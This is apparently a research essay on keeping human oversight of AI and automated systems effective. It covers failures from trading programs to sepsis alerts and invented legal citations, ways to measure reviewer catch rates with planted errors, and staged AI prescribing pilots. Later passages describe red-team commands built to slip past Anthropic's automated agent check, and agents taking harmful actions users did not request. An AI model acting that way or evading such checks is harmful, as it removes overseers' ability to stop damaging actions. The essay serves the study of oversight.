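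Tesla carried out the recall through a software update that gave inattentive drivers more warnings, and owners kept Autopilot. In April 2024 NHTSA began to examine whether the update was adequate, because crashes had continued. More warnings may not make drivers more attentive, since the Tesla drivers in the month-long trial learned to answer reminders before they escalated. A log of each driver's Autopilot use and gaze before and after the update would show whether the recall changed either.

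### Trading programs that stopped for minutes

During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. The two US market regulators traced the fall partly to a program that one investment firm was using to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its pace of selling to trading volume, without regard to price.

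Many other firms' programs paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could decide whether to continue. Some firms switched to manual trading, but they couldn't keep up with the volume and could trade only some of their usual shares. Their reliance on programs fell suddenly but only very briefly, partly because people could no longer trade at that speed.

In response to the crash, regulators added automatic halts for individual stocks whose price moved too fast. The programs made up a high and slightly rising share of trading in stock-index futures between 2014 and 2018, so traders hadn't abandoned them. Those figures start more than four years after the crash, so they would not show an earlier dip that lasted a year or two.

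The failure at Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, hit one company much harder. Its staff had installed new software on only seven of eight servers, and on 1 August 2012 old code on the eighth sent out millions of unintended orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly.

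Outside investors rescued Knight within a week, and in 2013 it merged with Getco, a high-speed trading firm. The company lost its independence because of a faulty program, but its business passed to a firm that relied on programs at least as heavily. Knight's collapse is therefore hardly visible in the market as a whole.

### A sepsis model and the hospitals that used it

Epic, which supplies electronic health records, had provided hundreds of US hospitals with a model meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight alerts was for a patient with sepsis.

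Doctors often caught sepsis before the software did. Only 7% of the sepsis patients were both flagged by the software and not given antibiotics in time. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. In 2022 the company revised the model and began to recommend that hospitals first train it on their own patients' data.

Michigan had switched the alerts off in April 2020, more than a year before the study appeared. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the model was raising too many false alarms. The hospital's reliance on the model ended all at once, but many of its clinicians may have been ignoring the alerts for months, as clinicians elsewhere do with most drug warnings. Without a count of hospitals that used the model before and after 2021, we can't tell whether the study led others to stop using it.

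### Invented citations in court

No regulator can stop every lawyer from using a chatbot, so court filings show more of what users do on their own. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recounts that a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalled hoping at the time that the story would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes, and called that hope naive.

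Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with fake legal content generated by AI. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 decisions in the spring of 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

The total can only grow, so it doesn't show whether the problem is getting worse. The quarterly figures for 2026 point the other way:

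| Quarter of 2026 | New cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 |

The drop from the first quarter to the third was 19%. The fourth quarter is on pace to end with about 200, but recent decisions may take some time to reach the database.

Lawyers don't seem to have achieved this by using AI less. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. If he is right, the AI gives lawyers fewer false citations to miss, and they may be checking no more than before. They may also be making mistakes that are harder to catch. Hicks describes AI errors ranging from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client, and a judge can't find those arguments by looking up a citation.

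The count is a rough measure in other ways. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court addressed the issue, including a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed, so the count will rise if courts look harder.

Repeated cases also don't prove that people fail to learn from their own mistakes. Most involve people representing themselves, who may be using a chatbot for a legal problem for the first time. Even if every user made this mistake only once, new users would keep the cases coming. But some people do repeat the mistake. In *ai hallucinations*, a collection of posts on Techdirt, Masnick describes lawyers for an American campaign group who were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief with more of them.

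Hicks notes that several law schools, including Berkeley's, now bar AI for most coursework. Such a ban can change the rules for every student on the same day, while practising lawyers continue as before.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and attributed them to a US airstrike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US military was using Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help select targets.

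AI's role in the strike is still an allegation. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, reported that Maven had recommended the site. The Pentagon had not published the review by late October. The officials blamed outdated intelligence and images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a secondhand account in a partisan newsletter. Press reports also describe ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

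Erfan's headline and that of a French article, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, present the AI as the cause, but both texts list over-reliance on it as one of several causes.

Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may have relied completely on the machine. An officer makes the final decision whether he approves a target after an hour of checking or after five seconds, and distinguishing the two cases would require a record of what he looked at.

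It is too early to say how the strike affected the military's reliance on Maven. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, described doubts about the technology in March, but these don't show that the military stopped using it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm to civilians, which bears on whether the military should rely on it. A monthly count of Maven's recommendations and how many of them officers rejected would show whether the military relies on it less than before.

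### Why famous failures can mislead

Failures usually become famous because the system was widely used or the failure harmed many people. Widely used systems are also the hardest to give up, so the well-known cases probably make reliance look more durable than it is.

Suppose 100 hospitals each see an AI tool make a serious error. Eighty have just started trying it and drop it within a week. The other 20 have built their work around it and keep using it. If journalists write only about those 20, hospitals will seem to keep relying on the tool after every failure, even though 80 of the 100 stopped using it.

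None of these failures has a comparison group either. Automated trading was growing before the Flash Crash, and it might have grown faster if the crash had not happened. Fixes also came soon after most of the failures, so people who kept using a machine were often relying on an improved version. For example, continued use of an aircraft fitted with new probes does not show that people ignored the crash.

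A better test would compare law firms where a judge has sanctioned one lawyer for invented citations with similar firms that have had no such case. Researchers could measure how often lawyers at each firm opened the cases they cited in the months before and after the sanction. If checking jumped at the firms with a sanctioned lawyer and then fell back, the failure caused a temporary drop in reliance. If checking rose equally at both groups of firms, the cause was probably something else, such as a new court rule.

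## What each pattern requires of human oversight

A log of approvals doesn't show how carefully anyone checked. The override rate is the easiest figure for an organisation to calculate from such a log, but it can fall either because the machine makes fewer mistakes or because reviewers check its output less carefully.

### Why override rates mislead

Suppose a bank's staff review an AI's recommendations on loans and reject only wrong ones. Their override rate is then

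override rate = machine's error rate × reviewers' catch rate

The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that reviewers notice. The override rate falls from 8% in January to 4% in July, and the bank wants to know why.

| | Machine's error rate | Catch rate | Override rate | Recommendations that are wrong and get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| July, if the machine improved | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% |
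| July, if staff checked less | 10% | 40% | 4% | 6% |

If the machine improved, half as many errors reach customers as before. If staff checked less, three times as many do.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends tracking whether reviewers disagree with an AI less over time and whether they take longer over more complex work. Both measures can suggest that attention is fading, but a bank would need to know the AI's error rate to interpret a fall in disagreement. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing it. That rule is good for large numbers of cases, but if only one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, a perfectly careful reviewer has about a 90% chance of seeing no errors to override in 100 cases.

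### Planting known errors

A seeded test measures the catch rate directly, by placing known errors among real cases and counting how many the reviewer notices. Airports have done this for years. Their X-ray systems insert stored images of bombs, guns and knives into the scans of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4%. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the item was a test image.

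In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of those items on average. Those who scored higher on projected threats also tended to do better on the covert tests, with nearly 50% higher odds of passing for each standard deviation.

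The scores are better for comparing people than for estimating how many real threats they would catch. Screeners found more of the projected threats than of the real items, perhaps because some projections look artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) examines this problem in detail. Average scores also rose over the four years, but screeners may have either become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored images. An organisation that reuses its planted errors could see its catch rate rise while its reviewers miss more real errors.

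Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. So a department that plants errors may not be typical of departments that don't.

The X-ray machines in this study had no automated detection of explosives, so the tests measured vigilance, not reliance on advice. For an AI advisor, the equivalent of a projected bomb is a planted wrong recommendation. The system has to cancel it once the reviewer has responded so that it never reaches a patient or customer.

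### Anthropic's planted commands

Anthropic ran a test of this kind before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work that required them to approve the agent's actions. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

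About 17% of the testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session caught it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. Some of the decline could arise because people who click through requests quickly reach the fiftieth sooner. The comparison also can't show whether a tester's attention faded gradually or stopped all at once.

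The setting probably lowered the catch rate. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if the agent deleted files. They didn't know what the test measured, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets customers run the agent for longer without stopping. And the comparison covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053, so the number of safe commands that each method blocks matters too.

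Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is very low. If people working on their own code caught three times as many, they would still miss more than half.

### Slow drift

A slow decline gives the most time to respond but the faintest signal. Suppose a hospital plants 100 wrong recommendations a month among its AI's real ones, and its doctors normally catch 80%. Chance alone moves the monthly result up or down, typically by one standard error:

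√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

If the true catch rate suddenly falls to 40%, the next result will be about ten standard errors below normal, and the hospital will notice at once. If the rate falls by one point a month, it will take eight months to reach 72%, which is two standard errors below normal. With no real decline, a result below 72% would occur by chance only about once in 50 months. But even in the eighth month of the decline, the hospital has only about a 50% chance of seeing a result that low.

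The hospital can detect the drift sooner by adding up the monthly shortfalls. After six months of drift, it should expect 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 more misses than normal. The standard error for 600 tests is about 10 misses, so the total is about two standard errors above normal. Planting 400 errors a month would halve the monthly standard error to two points and reveal the drift in about four months.

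All of this requires a fixed normal rate for comparison, measured over a long period. If the normal rate comes from a single month of 100 tests, the difference between two months has a standard error of 5.7 points, and the drift takes more than 11 months to reach twice that.

The right response depends on how quickly attention fades. If it fades within a shift, breaks can help. A newsletter by CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to miss more projected threats after ten minutes, and their performance then declined at an increasing rate. The EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, although little was known about how performance changes over longer periods.

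Breaks won't restore a skill lost over several years, as may have happened to pilots and endoscopists. For this kind of loss, Mitchell and colleagues recommend regularly doing the task without AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch unaided. Neither paper reports a trial showing that practice keeps catch rates up. A hospital could test this by giving half its doctors a week without AI every month and planting the same errors for everyone.

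Both works also recommend, as a safeguard, that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. However, in the heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues, participants who did this were no better at resisting a failing AI.

### Individual switches behind a steady average

When individuals stop checking one at a time, the average gives little warning, but individual records can show each switch almost immediately. If ten doctors share 100 planted errors equally each month and one stops checking altogether, the hospital's catch rate falls from 80% to 72%, which could just about be chance. But that doctor's own score falls from about eight out of ten to zero, and a doctor who still caught 80% of errors would score zero by chance only once in ten million months.

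Partial declines are harder to detect. If the doctor's catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, the hospital's average drops by four points, which is well within normal variation. The doctor would typically catch four of the ten errors. A doctor who still caught 80% would catch four or fewer only 0.6% of the time, but testing ten doctors would still produce a false alarm about every 16 months. The hospital should therefore retest the doctor before acting on one bad month.

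Ranking people by small differences takes far more tests. In the airport data, screeners needed an average of about 125 projected threats each to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took about 214 tests, which would take almost two years for a doctor who gets ten tests a month.

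If one reviewer has stopped checking, the hospital can have a colleague recheck that reviewer's recent cases, move the reviewer to other work for a while, or assign the reviewer fewer cases. But monitoring individuals is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Staff who expect punishment for a low score may learn to spot the planted cases and take less care with the rest.

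### A step ordered by an institution

An institution that introduces a new rule or default knows the date in advance, so it can measure beforehand how often people catch the AI's errors and make the change for some people first. It can also introduce the change in stages. Utah is doing this with Nolla Health's AI, which prescribes acne treatments, in a pilot due to end in October 2027.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

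1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

The state's own description, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, is stricter about the first stage and looser about later ones. Two physicians must independently approve each prescription at first, but later reviews are weekly and then monthly. To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and refuse every case it should. A severe adverse event returns the whole pilot to full review. The AI can therefore lose permission quickly but needs evidence to regain it, which is sensible when it has just caused harm.

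The weak point is the measure of agreement, because a physician who approves the AI's prescription without thinking still counts as agreeing with it. A physician who approved everything would produce 100% agreement and help the AI to advance, so careless checking would end the checks sooner. The state could prevent this by having physicians prescribe before they see the AI's choice, or by planting wrong prescriptions in the first stage.

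Small stages also can't rule out rare harm. If none of the first 100 patients suffers a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 600 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.5%. Another Utah pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, has larger stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

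In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend its first AI prescribing pilot, run by the company Doctronic, because the state had not consulted the board. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that companies define their own benchmarks and deploy first. The state replies that regulators must approve any benchmark a company proposes, and it has since set up regular meetings with a working group from the board.

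There is little evidence yet on whether staging works. About three months after the Doctronic pilot began, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that by then there had been no serious safety incidents and there was no robust evidence of benefit. The slow start suggests that the state wasn't moving companies to the next stage automatically.

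### Tipping that doesn't reverse

A group close to a tipping point may show a warning sign by responding more and more strongly to the same pressure. In the earlier example of a team with two stable states, each small fall in the advantage of care raised unverified use by more than the last, until unverified use jumped from 12% to 96%. A manager who saw only the first few rises would probably not be worried. Early action matters most here because, once the team has tipped, restoring the conditions from just before the jump doesn't bring checking back.

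Biswas tested three remedies in the simulated group of 400 people, with a poor AI, hard tasks and social proof set to 0.3. Regret is how much people lose by not making the best choice.

| Condition | Share of choices that people verified | Overreliance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 4% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Checking costs a quarter as much | 12% | Not stated | 0.24 |
| Social proof weakened by 40% | 17% | 0.39 | 0.20 |
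| People see colleagues checking | 100% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Making checking easier had the smallest effect, because people still saw their colleagues skipping it. Making checks visible worked best, but Biswas set the strength of this remedy at 1.0, more than three times the strength of the social proof it had to overcome. At lower strengths, the recovery was only partial. Nobody has tested these remedies on real teams, and a label such as "checked by Maria" could lead people to click a button without reading anything.

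The simulated group didn't show hysteresis, so these results don't prove that visible checking could bring back a team that had tipped. A safer plan is to have enough people who always check, whatever their colleagues do, to keep the team from tipping.

Automatic limits can help when a change is too fast for people to stop. During the Flash Crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused trading in the most affected futures for five seconds. According to the US regulators' 2010 report, prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Limits can also backfire. In January 2016, China introduced an automatic halt for its whole stock market. The halt ended trading early on two of its first four trading days, and China then suspended it. Traders may have hurried to sell before the halt could stop them.

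For an AI advisor, the limit could require a second reviewer for every recommendation whenever the catch rate falls below 60%. Like an exchange's trading halt, this requirement would take effect even if everyone in the department had stopped worrying about the AI.

### Abandonment after a failure

When people suddenly stop using an AI advisor after a failure, the records beforehand may look normal, so a supervisor has to prepare without a warning. The work goes back to people who may be out of practice, or too few to do it. A hospital that relies on AI to read scans could decide in advance who would read them if it switched the AI off, and have those people practise without it one day a month.

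Oversight also requires a way to judge whether to resume using the AI. Gao and Lee's simulated operators returned to repaired automation sooner when they could see how well it was working. A hospital could likewise keep running the AI in the background, hide its output from the treating doctors, and compare that output with the final diagnoses. If the AI's performance has recovered, doctors can start using it again, one type of scan at a time.

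Published scores let people weigh one bad error against a long record. The US National Hurricane Center compares its own forecasts with those of the models it uses and publishes the results. Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry wrote in September 2026 that Google DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths better than the centre's official forecasts that season, by up to 30% five days ahead. A forecaster who saw the model misplace one storm could check that record before deciding whether to ignore its next forecast.

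The centre has used AI models since June 2025, but nobody has shown how much of its reliance on them is due to the scores. Forecasts are also unusually easy to score, because everyone learns within days where the storm went. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

### What the law requires

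The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. In July 2026, The National Law Review reported that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

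Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. An organisation could train its reviewers and give them a stop button without finding out whether they would notice an error. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that oversight rules in general describe what overseers must do but contain little about whether they realistically can do it.

Ben Green made a more radical criticism in 2022, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because a human appears to be in charge. Before a government agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. Seeded tests could supply some of that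 evidence.

Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human oversight but redesign it. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise an AI all day lose the attention and skill the task requires. If a company also trains its agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to sound confident. The researchers present this as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

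They also consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a person can take their time evaluating a search result, whereas an agent may carry out many steps while its user tries to follow. This difference could make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which uses policing as its example, identifies a conflict that better design may not remove. When an AI does the analysis itself, checking it properly takes much of the time the AI was meant to save. Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to write a report. The AI drafts it in one minute, but a proper check takes 50. The police force saves nine minutes if she checks the draft and 59 if she doesn't. The conflict is much weaker when checking is quick, for example if a programmer can run a test in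 five minutes.

### When step-by-step approval should end

Some researchers and companies think people should stop approving each action an AI agent takes. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex tasks. It recommends that people make decisions at selected points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, and that requirements be looser for agents that have proved reliable.

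Anthropic's test strongly supports this for routine commands. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Having the testers review every command alongside the check would have meant hundreds of interruptions and raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

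An automated check can also miss the same kind of error in every session, whereas the people it replaces miss different things at different times. When Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's check with commands designed to get past it, the check missed 12% of them before improvements and 7% afterwards. An attacker who finds a gap could use it against every customer until Anthropic closes it. The automated check therefore needs seeded tests as much as people do, with errors its developers haven't seen.

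People could use the time they save to review plans, which Claude Code's users already reject far more often than single actions. Mitchell and colleagues also favour reviewing related actions together. But they cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A person or another program still has to compare the plan with the agent's actions.

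Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its test doesn't show that they would do this well, because it measured people approving routine requests on work that wasn't theirs. An organisation that requires human approval for its most dangerous actions should plant errors among those requests too, to see whether its reviewers catch any that the automated check misses.
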